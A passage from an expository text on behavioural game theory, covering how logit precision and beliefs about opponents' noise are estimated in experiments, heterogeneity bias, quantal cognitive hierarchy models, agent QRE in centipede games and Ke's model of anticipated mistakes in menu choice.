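Experiments with only a few games can't show whether a low λ̂ is typical or due to the choice of games. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end, so the data describe first attempts.

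Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, with no theory built in, and used its accuracy as the upper limit. They scored each theory by its completeness, which is its improvement over random guessing as a share of the network's improvement. Nash equilibrium scored only 22%.

Letting each player's λ̂ differ from her own λ improved the fit noticeably. In a preprint of the same title, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report that this change raised the score of QRE with risk aversion from 78% to 86%. It raised the score of a level-2 model, in which the player expects a noisy response to random play, from 79% to 86%. These versions of the models used the same parameters for all games.

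Zhu and colleagues then let neural networks set the level-2 model's parameters separately for each game, while keeping the logit rule and the calculation of expected payoffs. This version reached 96%. The average precision was 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices she expected from her opponent. Both numbers multiply differences in the same kind of utility, so people on average played as if their opponents responded to payoffs about a ninth as strongly as they did themselves.

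That average does not mean that the typical person holds a belief of 1.09, because the models predict the share of people who choose each action in a game, not individual choices. A population in which some people ignore their opponents and others predict them well could produce a similar estimate. But the direction of the estimate agrees with Weizsäcker's result, and the choices come from a far wider range of games.

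### Asking people what they expect

Estimating λ̂ from choices shows what people would have to believe for their choices to make sense, but an experimenter can also ask people what they believe. *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (Alempaki, Colman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 100 students played eight games once each, with three actions per player. In each game, the students first ranked the possible pairs of payoffs by how much they liked them, then estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action. They then chose their own action, with both earlier answers still on the screen.

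Only 54% of the choices were best responses to the beliefs the students had just stated, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. Assuming that the students were risk-averse left the average at 54%. Some students disliked unequal payoffs, and replacing money with each student's own ranking of the outcomes raised the figure to 57%. Students made costlier mistakes less often, as in the logit rule. When they did not choose their best action, they gave up an average of £2 in expected payoff, in games where the largest prize was £10.

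The students' beliefs were fairly accurate on average. They gave a probability of 52% to their opponents' level-1 action, which is the best response to random play, and opponents chose it 50% of the time. A student who was sure that her opponent would play it should have chosen her own level-2 action, but students chose the level-1 action 50% of the time and the level-2 action 41% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the best response to a 52% chance of an action can differ from the best response to certainty. Still, it suggests that some students expected others to respond to payoffs and then acted as if others chose at random. A model fitted only to their choices could produce a low λ̂ even though their stated beliefs do not imply one.

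Stated beliefs can also be wrong in the other direction. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) used six versions of lopsided matching pennies, one with payoffs in the same proportions as the Ochs game. In the main part of the experiment, 110 students first played without stating beliefs. In a later stage, they estimated how often people in the other role had chosen a given action in the first stage, and then played again. Each version came up five times in that stage, and nobody received feedback.

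Column players expected Row to choose the action with the large prize much more often than she did. In the two-parameter model, they overestimated how strongly she responded to payoffs. Row players' beliefs about Column were close to correct on average. Friedman and Ward suggest that the large prize catches both players' attention. Column assumes that Row will go for it, while Row also considers that Column will try to stop her. If so, Column expects Row to choose precisely but with little foresight. A single λ̂ cannot represent that combination because it mixes how precisely the opponent chooses with how far ahead they think.

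The beliefs were also noisy. When the same person stated a belief about the same game five times, the highest and lowest answers differed by an average of 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players. Friedman and Ward found no trend that would suggest learning. They also ruled out mere reporting errors, because a person's choices tended to change with her stated beliefs.

To compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices, they predicted each person's choices with one source of noise removed. They kept only the noise in choices by replacing her five beliefs with their median, and only the noise in beliefs by assuming she best responded to each one. For Row players, both predictions missed the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. For Column players, the error was 13 points with only noisy choices and 16 with only noisy beliefs. Predicting random play would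 have missed by 36 points for Row players and 41 for Column players.

Ordinary QRE has no noise in beliefs, so a λ fitted only to choices has to account for both noisy beliefs and noisy choices. Friedman and Ward illustrate the problem with a hypothetical matching pennies game in which Row plays Up 60% of the time, where Up has an expected payoff of 32 and Down has one of 12. If Up instead paid exactly 32 and Down exactly 12 whatever Column did, Row would no longer have to guess his behaviour and might play Up 95% of the time. A QRE fitted to the first game would still predict 60%, because the expected payoffs are the same.

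### A belief about others or a failure to think about them

At λ̂ = 0, a player treats all of her opponent's actions as equally likely. She might think that he chooses at random, or she might never have looked at his payoffs. Her choices would be the same in both cases, so a researcher who estimates λ̂ from choices alone cannot tell which is true.

Alempaki and colleagues cite studies that tracked what players examined before choosing and found that a non-negligible fraction never looked at their opponent's payoffs.

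Another test is to ask people what they expect and see whether they then play differently. Someone with a settled belief has no reason to change her action when she states it, but someone who had not thought about her opponent might. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, Row players chose the large-prize action less often after they began stating beliefs. That action is the best response to random play, so the change suggests that some of them had not been considering Column's incentives. Repetition cannot explain the result, because another 54 students played both stages without stating beliefs and their behaviour did not change. Column players who stated beliefs hardly changed their play, perhaps because Row's attraction to a large prize is obvious without prompting.

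Alempaki and colleagues found no such effect. A separate group of 94 students played the same eight games without ranking payoffs or stating beliefs, and their choices were much like those of the students who did both. If inattention was the problem, prompting students to pay attention was not enough to fix it. They may also have needed help turning beliefs into choices, since almost half of the prompted students' choices did not fit the stated beliefs in front of them.

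The neural-network estimates give the inattention account some further support. If λ̂ were a considered judgement about the opponent, it should be lower in games that are harder for him. In the preprint by Zhu and colleagues, measurable features of the games, such as the number of reasoning steps needed and the spread of the payoffs, explain 33% of the variation in people's own precision but only 2% of the variation in λ̂. Part of this difference may come from the method, because the regression penalises large coefficients. The same penalty removes more of the pattern from λ̂, which averages about 1, than from people's own precision, which averages about 9. Even so, a λ̂ that stays low however hard the game is for the opponent looks more like a default than a judgement about him.

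## Estimating precision when people differ

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value they work out how probable the observed choices would be, and they keep the value that makes those choices most probable. Suppose that 100 people choose between two options, one worth 1 more than the other, and that 73 of them pick the better one. If P is the logit probability of the better option, the logarithm of the likelihood is

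73 log P + 27 log(1 − P)

The log-likelihood is −69.3 at λ = 0, −60.9 at λ = 0.5, −58.3 at λ = 1 and −66.7 at λ = 2. It peaks at λ = log(73/27) = 0.99, where P is exactly 73%. Papers often drop the minus sign, in which case a lower number means a better fit. The data are about 2.7 times as likely for each point by which the log-likelihood is higher.

Games need an extra step, because λ also affects what the other players do and therefore what each action is worth. The researcher solves for the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at each candidate λ and uses its choice probabilities. When a game has several equilibria, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) follows the usual practice of selecting the one on the path that starts from uniform play.

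Counting correct guesses would be a poor substitute for likelihood. A model that gives the better option a 73% probability and one that gives it 99% make the same guess every time, so they get the same number right. But the second model gives each of the 27 mistakes a probability of only 1%, which brings its log-likelihood down to −125.

### Payoff units and the size of the stakes

Since λ depends on the unit of payoff, researchers who combine experiments must first put the payoffs on one scale. Wright and Leyton-Brown combined ten sets of experiments in which a point was worth from 1 to 10 US cents, sometimes paid as a small chance of winning a prize. They converted all payoffs to expected cents before fitting any model.

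The conversion is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that people respond to a cent the same way in every experiment. If they do, raising the stakes has the same effect as raising λ. In the Ochs game at λ = 1.5, Row plays Up 61% of the time and Column plays Left 41% of the time. Multiplying every payoff by four is equivalent to raising λ to 6, which changes these figures to 59% and 24% but leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged.

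McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this prediction by varying the size of the payoffs in lopsided games similar to the Ochs game, and found little support for it. If people play the same way after all the payoffs quadruple, the λ that fits their choices must fall to a quarter of its value. That λ then describes how people respond to payoffs of a particular size, so a researcher can't apply it to larger ones.

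When McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let precision (λ) differ between people, the model fitted their data significantly better. These differences may be connected to the weak response to higher stakes, since a population with some very noisy people responds less than a model with any single λ would predict.

### Why a mixture of logit choosers is not a logit chooser

Suppose everyone in a population follows the logit rule exactly, but half have λ = 0 and the other half have λ = 5, so the average is 2.5. The table shows how often the population as a whole picks the better of two options, and the single λ that would produce the same frequency.

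| Payoff difference | Population picks the better option | Single λ that fits | Frequency if everyone had λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61.6% | 2.35 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 74.7% | 1.08 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.37 | 99.9% |

For a single logit chooser, the log odds of picking the better option equal λ times the payoff difference, so they rise linearly with it. But the population's log odds level off, because the random half picks the worse option half of the time however large the difference gets. The population therefore picks the better option at most 75% of the time.

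A researcher who estimated a precision of 2.35 from the first problem would predict 91% for the second, where the true figure is 75%. Pooling the two problems does not help much. With equal numbers of choices from each, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.14, which predicts 56% for the first problem and 76% for the second. Collecting more choices would make the researcher more confident in these wrong numbers without correcting them.

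Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that a single λ errs in a predictable direction. His result covers symmetric games with two actions, where the equilibrium payoffs of the actions differ by some amount d. The m players have precisions λ₁ to λ_m and share a response curve q, so that a player with precision λᵢ chooses the better action with probability q(λᵢd). The single λ that reproduces the population's choices is the solution of

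q(λd) = (1/m) Σ q(λᵢd)

Suppose that q is convex below zero and concave above it, as the logit curve is. Golman then shows that:

- λ is never higher than the average of the λᵢ, and equals it only if they are all the same.
- As d approaches zero, λ approaches that average, provided that the slope of q at zero is finite.
- Under the logit rule, as d grows without bound, λ approaches the lowest precision in the population.

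The first part holds because the curve is concave, so the average of its heights at several points is at most its height at the average point. A precise person facing a large payoff difference already chooses correctly almost every time, so extra precision hardly changes her choices. Nearly all of the population's mistakes come from its noisiest members, and the fitted λ mostly reflects them.

Golman illustrates this with a game from a 1972 study by Guyer and Rapoport, in which one action always paid 1 more than the other and people chose it 90% of the time. A single λ of log 9, or about 2.2, fits this exactly. A population in which half the people have a precision of 1.39 and half have a precision of 461 would fit too. If the experimenter divided all the payoffs by 100, this population would still choose the better action 75% of the time, while a researcher using the original estimate would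 expect 51%. The single λ that fits the new choices would be about 108.

More generally, Golman proves that for any estimate from one such game and any other positive number, some population fits the estimate and would produce the other number in some second game. Researchers therefore can't use one estimate to bound the next unless they know something about how people differ. They can still predict that people should choose the worse action at least 10% of the time in the scaled-down game, because smaller payoff differences make mistakes more common.

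With three or more actions, a single λ generally can't reproduce the population's choices exactly, so Golman simulated such games and fitted λ by maximum likelihood. The estimate was below the true average in 93% of 8,013 simulations and averaged 85% of the true value.

### Fitting the same people in seventeen games

Heterogeneous QRE lets people differ in precision (λ) while keeping their beliefs correct. It is the subjective model of Rogers and colleagues with the added requirement that everyone knows the true distribution of λ, although only each player knows her own. People in the same role agree about what each action is worth and differ only in how strongly they respond to that value. If everyone has the same λ, the model becomes ordinary QRE. Truncated QRE also lets people underestimate how precise others are.

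The experiment took place at two Californian universities in 2004. Its 74 subjects played 17 matrix games once each, with a new random opponent every time. Twelve were rescaled versions of games that Stahl and Wilson had designed to study steps of reasoning. Rogers and colleagues fitted each model twice, first with separate parameters for every game and then with one set for all of them. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

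| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 1329 | 1329 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1103 | 1239 |
| QRE | 1134 | 1192 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 1132 | 1183 |
| Truncated QRE | 1093 | 1164 |
| Observed frequencies (best possible) | 1055 | 1055 |

Within single games, letting precision vary improved the total by less than 2 points, and Rogers and colleagues could not reject ordinary QRE in any game. But this doesn't show that the subjects were equally precise. Golman's equation implies that a single λ can match any mixture of precisions in a game with two actions. Most of these games had three actions, where a mixture produces choice frequencies that a single λ can't match, but 74 people may be too few to detect the difference.

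The mixture becomes detectable when the games are pooled, because payoff differences then vary. Heterogeneous QRE fit the pooled data better than ordinary QRE by 9 points, a highly significant difference. The best-fitting distribution of λ ran from 0 to 0.24, the widest range the model allowed for its average of 0.12. Ordinary QRE's single λ was 0.10, so it underestimated the average, as Golman's result predicts, but only slightly.

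Pooling made every model fit worse. QRE lost 58 points when a single λ replaced the 17 separate ones. If λ had been the same in every game, the 16 extra parameters would have gained only about 8 points by fitting chance variation. The separate estimates were between 0.05 and 0.18 in 12 of the games, but they were 0.03, 0.42 and 0.98 in three others and infinite in the remaining two. Some of this spread matters less than it seems to, because in some games a large change in λ hardly changes the predicted choices.

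The cognitive hierarchy model lost 136 points and went from second place to last. Its one parameter, the average number of reasoning steps, ranged from 0 to almost 14 across the games. In one game, 63% of subjects chose the Nash equilibrium action. Players in the model start from random play and never reach that action, however many steps they take. The model's best fit for that game was uniformly random choice, while QRE predicted that 64% would choose the equilibrium action.

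These results count against treating λ as a trait that stays fixed across games. Almost the same people played all 17 games, so a change in who was playing cannot explain why the estimates changed. Differences between people can change the estimates through the mixture effect, but heterogeneous QRE allows for that effect and recovered only 9 of the 58 points. The rest must come from the games, or from something the model gets wrong, such as people's beliefs. People who are more precise than others in one game may still be more precise in the next, but the experiment can't settle this because each person made only one choice per game.

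Precision varies between games partly because some games are more difficult than others. Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from the features of their games that were associated with low precision. They tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. In games with a higher index, people took longer to decide, were less certain that they had chosen well, and responded less strongly to payoff differences.

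The correlations with response time and uncertainty were only 0.23 and 0.24. A mixture of precise and noisy people could also produce part of the weaker response, since the index includes the scale of the payoffs. But such a mixture would not explain why people were slower and less confident, so difficulty probably has some effect of its own.

### Options that appear twice

Estimates of λ also depend on how the researcher lists the options. Transport economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem, and it has the same cause as the example of the pony and the two bicycles. Suppose that taking the car is worth 1 more than taking the bus and that 73% of people drive. If the researcher lists one bus, the estimate of λ is 1. If half of the buses are red and half are blue, and the researcher lists them separately, each colour gets 13.5% of the choices and the estimate rises to 1.69, even though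 nobody's behaviour has changed.

Under the logit rule, listing an option twice doubles its weight from exp(λu) to 2 exp(λu), which is the same as adding (log 2)/λ to its payoff. At the pooled λ of 0.10 from the 17 games, a second copy therefore has the same effect as adding about 7 cents, which is large because most payoffs in those games were between 10 and 100 cents.

Rogers and colleagues included four games with duplicated actions to see whether people respond in this way. One was a lopsided game of matching pennies. Row got 50 for Up-Left, 20 for Down-Right and 10 otherwise, while Column got 20 whenever Row got 10, and 10 otherwise. Down and Right each appeared twice. The table compares the results with the best-fitting predictions. The table's last column shows the predictions at the same λ of 0.12 if each action appeared only once.

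| | Observed | Cognitive hierarchy | QRE | QRE without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 78% | 73% | 51% | 73% |
| Column plays Left | 71% | 50% | 33% | 37% |

QRE greatly overestimated how often people would choose the duplicated actions. The copies account for most of the error for Row, since the prediction without them is close to what people did, but they account for very little of the error for Column. With Row playing Up 78% of the time, Column's expected payoff was 12.2 from Left and 17.8 from Right, yet most Column players chose Left. With or without copies, logit QRE cannot predict that most players will choose the action with the lower expected payoff.

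The cognitive hierarchy did better partly because Down was listed twice. Its level-0 players choose uniformly from the list, so a level-0 Row player plays one of the two Downs two thirds of the time, and Left is the best response. If Down appeared only once, a level-1 Column player would be indifferent between Left and Right. The cognitive hierarchy is therefore also sensitive to how the options are listed, but through the beliefs of level-1 players rather than their noise.

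Another of the games, based on a card game by O'Neill, gave Row two copies of the joker. Row players chose either copy only 14% of the time, compared with 36% in O'Neill's original experiment, which had a single joker. The two experiments used different people and procedures, but the result is no evidence that a second copy makes players choose the joker more often.

The usual remedy is to model the choice in stages, so that people first choose between car and bus and then pick the colour of the bus. That works when the groups are obvious, but in many games some actions are merely similar, and the researcher has to decide which to group before estimating λ.

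### Which models predict new games

Rogers and colleagues judged the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, which favours flexible models. Wright and Leyton-Brown instead fitted each model to nine tenths of their games, scored it on the rest, and repeated this with many different splits. Their ten data sets contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices, mostly from people playing a game for the first time.

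In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so the theory alone gave the data a probability of zero. To compare it with other models, Wright and Leyton-Brown added a chance that players choose at random, and the best-fitting value of that chance was well over one half.

QRE predicted more accurately than the cognitive hierarchy in some data sets and less accurately in others, including the combined one. The most accurate of the existing models was quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson introduced in 1994. It includes both noise and limited reasoning. Level-0 players choose at random, and level-1 players make a logit response to random play. Level-2 players make a logit response to what they expect from level-1 players, whose precision they may misjudge.

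The precisions estimated for quantal level-k are hard to take literally. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, used a sample from nine of the data sets and found a median precision of 3.1 for level-1 players and 0.18 for level-2 players. It would be odd if people who think further ahead were 17 times less sensitive to payoffs. The order reversed in the later analysis of all ten data sets, where the medians were 0.16 for level-1 players and 0.56 for level-2 players.

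In both analyses, level-2 players seemed to attribute very low precision to level-1 players. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this estimate may be compensating for something the model leaves out. If level-2 players expect a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents, a model in which they expect only level-1 opponents can approximate that belief by making those opponents noisier. Some low estimates of perceived precision may therefore come from the same mixture problem, this time in people's beliefs.

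To test this idea, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared 29 variants of the model. They recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy with two parameters: the average number of reasoning steps and a single λ shared by all players. Players make logit responses to the true mixture of lower levels and know how precise those levels are. On games not used for fitting, this model assigned the observed choices roughly 60 times the likelihood that five-parameter quantal level-k did. In a version with three levels above zero, giving each level its own precision improved predictions only slightly.

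People can differ in how noisy they are even when a model with a single λ works well. Level-0 players behave as if their precision were zero, and an estimated 32% of people are in that group in the quantal level-k model. A quantal cognitive hierarchy therefore already contains a mixture like the one in the example above, where some people ignore payoffs and others respond to them.

Later work has looked for better descriptions of level-0 players. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that these players can still think about their choices, as long as they don't reason about what others will do. They might, for example, pick the action with the highest possible payoff.

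The neural network GameNet learns a model of level-0 behaviour from data and then applies steps of reasoning to it. *ElementaryNet* (2025) proves that GameNet's level-0 part can come arbitrarily close to a logit response to an opponent who aims for their own highest payoff. That response is already strategic reasoning, so accurate predictions from GameNet can't show how many steps of reasoning people take.

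Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023), in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, estimate differences between people instead of assuming a Poisson distribution of levels. They use data from 49 rounds of a laboratory version of a Swedish lottery, in which the lowest number that only one person picks wins. They start with a guess about how common each level is, compute the logit choices of every level, and find the mix of levels that best matches each player's record. They then use the average of these mixes as the next guess and repeat until the guess settles.

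The result was almost 50% closer to the observed choices than the standard quantal cognitive hierarchy, by the paper's measure of distance. But all the data come from one game, so they do not show whether a person's estimated level would stay the same in another game.

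## Planning around one's own later mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) treats every later move as the choice of a separate agent, even when the same player makes it. That agent has the player's payoffs but makes its own random errors.

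If players move one at a time and see all the earlier moves, nobody has to solve for beliefs and choices together. Goeree and colleagues describe how to work backwards instead:

1. The player who moves last knows what each action pays, and the logit rule turns these payoffs into probabilities.
2. Those probabilities give every player's expected payoff from reaching the last move.
3. The player who moves just before treats her expected payoff as the value of letting the game continue, and also chooses by the logit rule. The calculation then goes back one move at a time to the start.

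As λ grows without bound, the result approaches an equilibrium in which every player does the best she can at every move. At any finite λ, every position in the game has some chance of occurring, so players can always use Bayes' rule to work out what earlier moves reveal. Ordinary game theory needs extra assumptions about positions that perfect players would never reach.

### What the centipede game says about self-prediction

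In the four-move centipede game that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, player 1 makes the first and third moves and player 2 makes the second and fourth. Player 2 has to predict her own later choice, because whether she should pass at move 2 depends partly on what she would do at move 4. The table gives the payoffs in cents and the share of players who took the money when they had the chance. If everyone passes, player 1 gets 640 and player 2 gets 160.

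| Move | Payoffs if taken (player 1, player 2) | Observed | Power rule | Logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20, 80 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 160, 40 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80, 320 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The last two columns are AQRE predictions. The power rule is Luce's rule with strengths u^λ in place of exp(λu), so its fitted λ of 1.16 is an exponent, not a logit precision. Goeree and colleagues use it because every pass doubles the payoffs. For a logit chooser, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so the logit rule predicts almost perfect play at the last move. Under the power rule, choice probabilities depend only on the ratio between payoffs, which doubling leaves unchanged.

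A single exponent of 1.16 works for both this game and a six-move version with payoffs of up to $25.60. The logit rule needs a different precision for each, 1.70 per dollar in the short game and 0.61 in the long one, according to the corrected estimates in McKelvey and Palfrey's (2015) *Erratum to* the 1998 paper. Both rules still reproduce the rise in taking as the game goes on, without assuming the altruism that researchers had previously used to explain why people pass.

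At move 2, player 2 can take 80. If she passes, player 1 takes with probability 0.37 and leaves her 40. Otherwise she reaches move 4, where the power rule says she will take 320 with probability 0.69 and pass by mistake, for 160, with probability 0.31. Passing is therefore worth

0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × (0.69 × 320 + 0.31 × 160) ≈ 185

and she takes with probability 80^1.16 / (80^1.16 + 185^1.16), or about 0.27.

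If she expected no error from herself at move 4 and player 1's behaviour at move 3 stayed the same, passing would be worth 0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × 320 ≈ 216, and she would take with probability 0.24. Under the logit rule the gap is even smaller, 0.32 against 0.30.

These data therefore barely test whether people predict their own mistakes. Players made 261 decisions at move 2, so chance would typically shift the observed frequency by about 0.03, which is as large as the difference between the two predictions. Both predictions are also more than 0.10 below the observed 0.38. Beliefs about the other player affect the predictions far more. If player 1 also expected no error at move 4, he would take with probability 0.69 at move 3, and a player 2 who knew this would take with probability 0.37 at move 2.

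A newer experiment suggests that some of those beliefs about others are wrong. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people played six different six-move centipede games. When they decided move by move, a model that combines logit choice with the belief that other players reason less deeply than oneself had a log-likelihood 55 points higher than AQRE.

Hu and colleagues also had the same people write down a plan for the whole game in advance, which changes the expected loss from a later mistake. In the four-move game, player 2 gains 160 cents by taking at move 4. If she is a logit chooser with a precision of 1.70, she takes 94% of the time once she reaches that move. If she instead chooses at the outset between the plans "pass, then take" and "pass, then pass", her choice matters only if player 1 passes twice, which happened about a third of the time.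 The expected difference between the plans is then about 53 cents, and she picks the better one only 71% of the time. AQRE assumes that she makes each decision when she reaches that move, so her choice at move 4 depends on the full 160 cents.

*Noisy Foresight* reports a single-player experiment in which people had to reason only about their own future actions. They made substantial mistakes compared with perfect foresight. The model that best explained their behaviour assumes that people expect to make more mistakes when the payoffs of their future actions are more similar. The logit rule predicts this pattern, although people could expect it and still misjudge how often they err overall.

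### Ke's two-stage model

In Ke's model, a person makes a noisy choice of menu and then a noisy choice from that menu. The options on each menu are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with fixed probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery. The model's main assumption is an axiom called rational expectation of mistakes, which Ke states entirely in terms of observable choices.

Suppose a menu offers a sure payoff of 1 and a sure payoff of 0, measured in utility, and a person picks the 1 from it with probability 0.73. Ke defines the menu's comparable lottery as the one that pays 1 with probability 0.73 and 0 otherwise. This lottery gives her the same chance of each payoff as the menu does, but she has no second choice to make. The axiom requires her to choose among menus with the same probabilities as she would choose among their comparable lotteries.

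An experimenter could test this by offering some people the menu and others the lottery, each against the same alternative. Someone who expects never to pick the 0 by mistake would choose the menu more often than the lottery, which violates the axiom. But the axiom also assumes that people care only about outcomes and their probabilities, so someone who predicts herself perfectly but enjoys having a choice would violate it too. A violation therefore does not prove that a person misjudges her own noise.

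Together with five other axioms, including a version of Luce's condition and the usual consistency requirement for preferences over lotteries, this implies that the value of a menu is

U(menu) = Σ ρ(p) U(p)

where ρ(p) is the true probability that she will choose lottery p from the menu. At both stages, she chooses an item of value u with probability proportional to φ(u), where φ is some increasing function. The lotteries make it possible to measure utility separately from noise. Her most frequent choices between lotteries show how she values their outcomes, and φ then follows from how quickly the frequencies change with value.

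The logit rule is the special case φ(u) = exp(λu). Ke measures how prone a person is to error with the ratio φ(u)/φ′(u), which for the logit rule equals 1/λ regardless of how good the options are overall.

Ke tested this on two classes of doctoral students with a pair of questions based on the Allais paradox. The first offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. The second replaced an 89% chance of nothing in both options with an 89% chance of $1 million, so the choice was between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. The difference in expected utility is the same in both questions, so the logit rule predicts the same frequencies. But the students chose the option with the $5 million prize less often in the second question.

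One explanation is that people make more errors when all the options are good. Ke shows that φ(u) = u^λ has this property, since its measure of error is u/λ, which rises with u. This is the power rule that Goeree and colleagues fitted to the centipede game.

Ke also extends the model to any number of stages by working backwards from the last. The extended model gives the same values as AQRE when one person makes all the moves and chooses by the logit rule.

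### Three values for the same set of options

Suppose that a person can have a sure 0.8 now, or keep a later choice between 1 and 0, and that her precision is 1 at both stages. There are three ways she might value the later choice:

- If she is naive, she expects to pick the better option every time, so the later choice is worth the maximum, 1.
- If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will pick the 1 only 73% of the time. She values the later choice at its average payoff, Σρu = 0.73.
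- If her tastes really change, she will pick whichever option is better for her at that moment. The later choice is then worth the soft value, (1/λ) log Σ exp(λu) = log(e + 1) = 1.31.

| Value she uses | Value of the later choice | Probability that she keeps it | Average payoff if the noise is mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.55 | 0.762 |
| Average payoff | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.767 |
| Soft value | 1.31 | 0.63 | 0.757 |

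The soft value exceeds 1 because it includes the shocks. By the logit rule, log ρ = λu − log Σ exp(λu) for every option, so the soft value equals u − (1/λ) log ρ whichever option one puts in. Averaging over the options, weighted by how often she picks each, gives

soft value = Σρu − (1/λ) Σρ log ρ

The first term is the sophisticated value, 0.73, and the second is the average shock of the option she picks, 0.58. She picks the option with an average value of 0 only when its shock is large, about 1.31 on average. Those choices are therefore as good for her as the others under the taste-shock reading, but she gets 0 from them under the mistake reading.

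The two readings also differ on whether a duplicate option adds value. Two options worth 0.8 each have a combined soft value of 0.8 + log 2, or about 1.49. That makes sense for two restaurants that are equally good on average, since she can go to whichever appeals to her that evening. If the noise is mistakes, a second identical option adds nothing, and both the maximum and the average payoff remain 0.8.

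An experimenter could tell the three values apart by varying the sure amount until the person chooses it half the time. That amount would be 1 for a naive person, 0.73 for a sophisticated person and 1.31 for a person whose tastes change. Reinforcement-learning algorithms use versions of all three values.

The taste-shock reading does not specify what the shocks affect. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) distinguish shocks to consumption, which change how much someone enjoys an outcome when she gets it, from shocks to actions, which also affect the act of choosing a menu. The table's probability of 0.63 assumes shocks to actions. If shocks affected only consumption and the 0.8 did not vary, she would keep the later choice every time.

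Frick and colleagues show that when shocks affect only consumption, keeping more options open never makes a person worse off, because she correctly expects to use them well. Many statistical models in economics add shocks to actions because this makes estimation easier, but it can make people in the model avoid keeping options open even when doing so is free.

For example, suppose a person will receive one of two items next year, each worth 0 on average, and her precision is 1. She can commit to either item now or decide next year, and she values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. Waiting has a value of 0.9 log 2, so its weight in the logit rule is 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87, while committing to each item has a weight of 1. She therefore commits early 52% of the time, although waiting carries no penalty and she would know her tastes better next year. As in the red and blue bus problem, each option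 gets its own shock, so she commits more often because there are two ways to do it.

### When a better option makes the set worse

If the noise represents mistakes, improving one option can lower the value of the set of options. The table shows a choice between an option worth 1 and another whose value varies, when precision is 1.

| Value of the other option | Probability of picking it | Average payoff of the set | Soft value of the set |
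|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.002 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

An option worth −5 is so obviously bad that she almost never picks it. Raising its value to 0 reduces the loss from each mistake from 6 to 1, but makes mistakes more than a hundred times as frequent, so the average payoff falls from 0.985 to 0.73. The soft value rises throughout, because it counts any improvement to an option as a gain.

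If the options differ by d, the average loss from mistakes is

d / (1 + exp(λd))

With two options, the loss from mistakes is zero when they are equally good and approaches zero again as the gap d between them grows. The loss is greatest, at about 0.28/λ, when d is about 1.28/λ. A moderately worse alternative therefore does more harm than one that is slightly worse or much worse.

Ke gives an example in which both options on a menu improve but the menu becomes worse. The first menu contains an option worth 2 and an extremely bad one. The person almost never picks the bad option, so the menu is worth close to 2. The second menu contains options worth 2.1 and 1. At λ = 1 it is worth only 1.825, because the person picks the worse option about a quarter of the time.

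One might think that a better model of mistakes would avoid this result, but Ke proves that no model can have all three of these properties:

- Monotonicity: if one option in a pair improves and the other does not get worse, the pair becomes more valuable.
- Betweenness: the value of a pair lies between the values of its two options.
- Reducibility: as one option becomes arbitrarily bad, the value of the pair approaches the value of the other option.

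The proof starts with two options that are both worth u. By betweenness, the pair is also worth u. If the second option then gets steadily worse without limit, monotonicity implies that the pair's value drops below u and keeps falling. But by reducibility, this value must approach u, which is a contradiction.

The logit model of mistakes violates monotonicity. A person who picks the worse of two options a fixed 10% of the time, whatever the payoffs, satisfies monotonicity and betweenness but not reducibility, since a terrible option lowers the value of her choice set further as it gets worse. The soft value violates betweenness, since it values a pair of options worth 1 and 0 at 1.31, more than either option is worth. Which property to drop therefore depends partly on how the person makes mistakes. Improving an option can make a set worse if disastrous mistakes become very rare as they become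 more obvious, but not if a slip of the hand is equally likely whatever the stakes.

### Paying to remove an option

A sophisticated person who makes mistakes may prefer to have fewer options. In the example, removing the option worth 0 raises the value of the later choice from 0.73 to 1, so she would give up as much as 0.27 to remove it. A naive person would give up nothing, since she does not expect to pick that option. A person with changing tastes would want something in return for losing it, because its removal lowers her soft value from 1.31 to 1.

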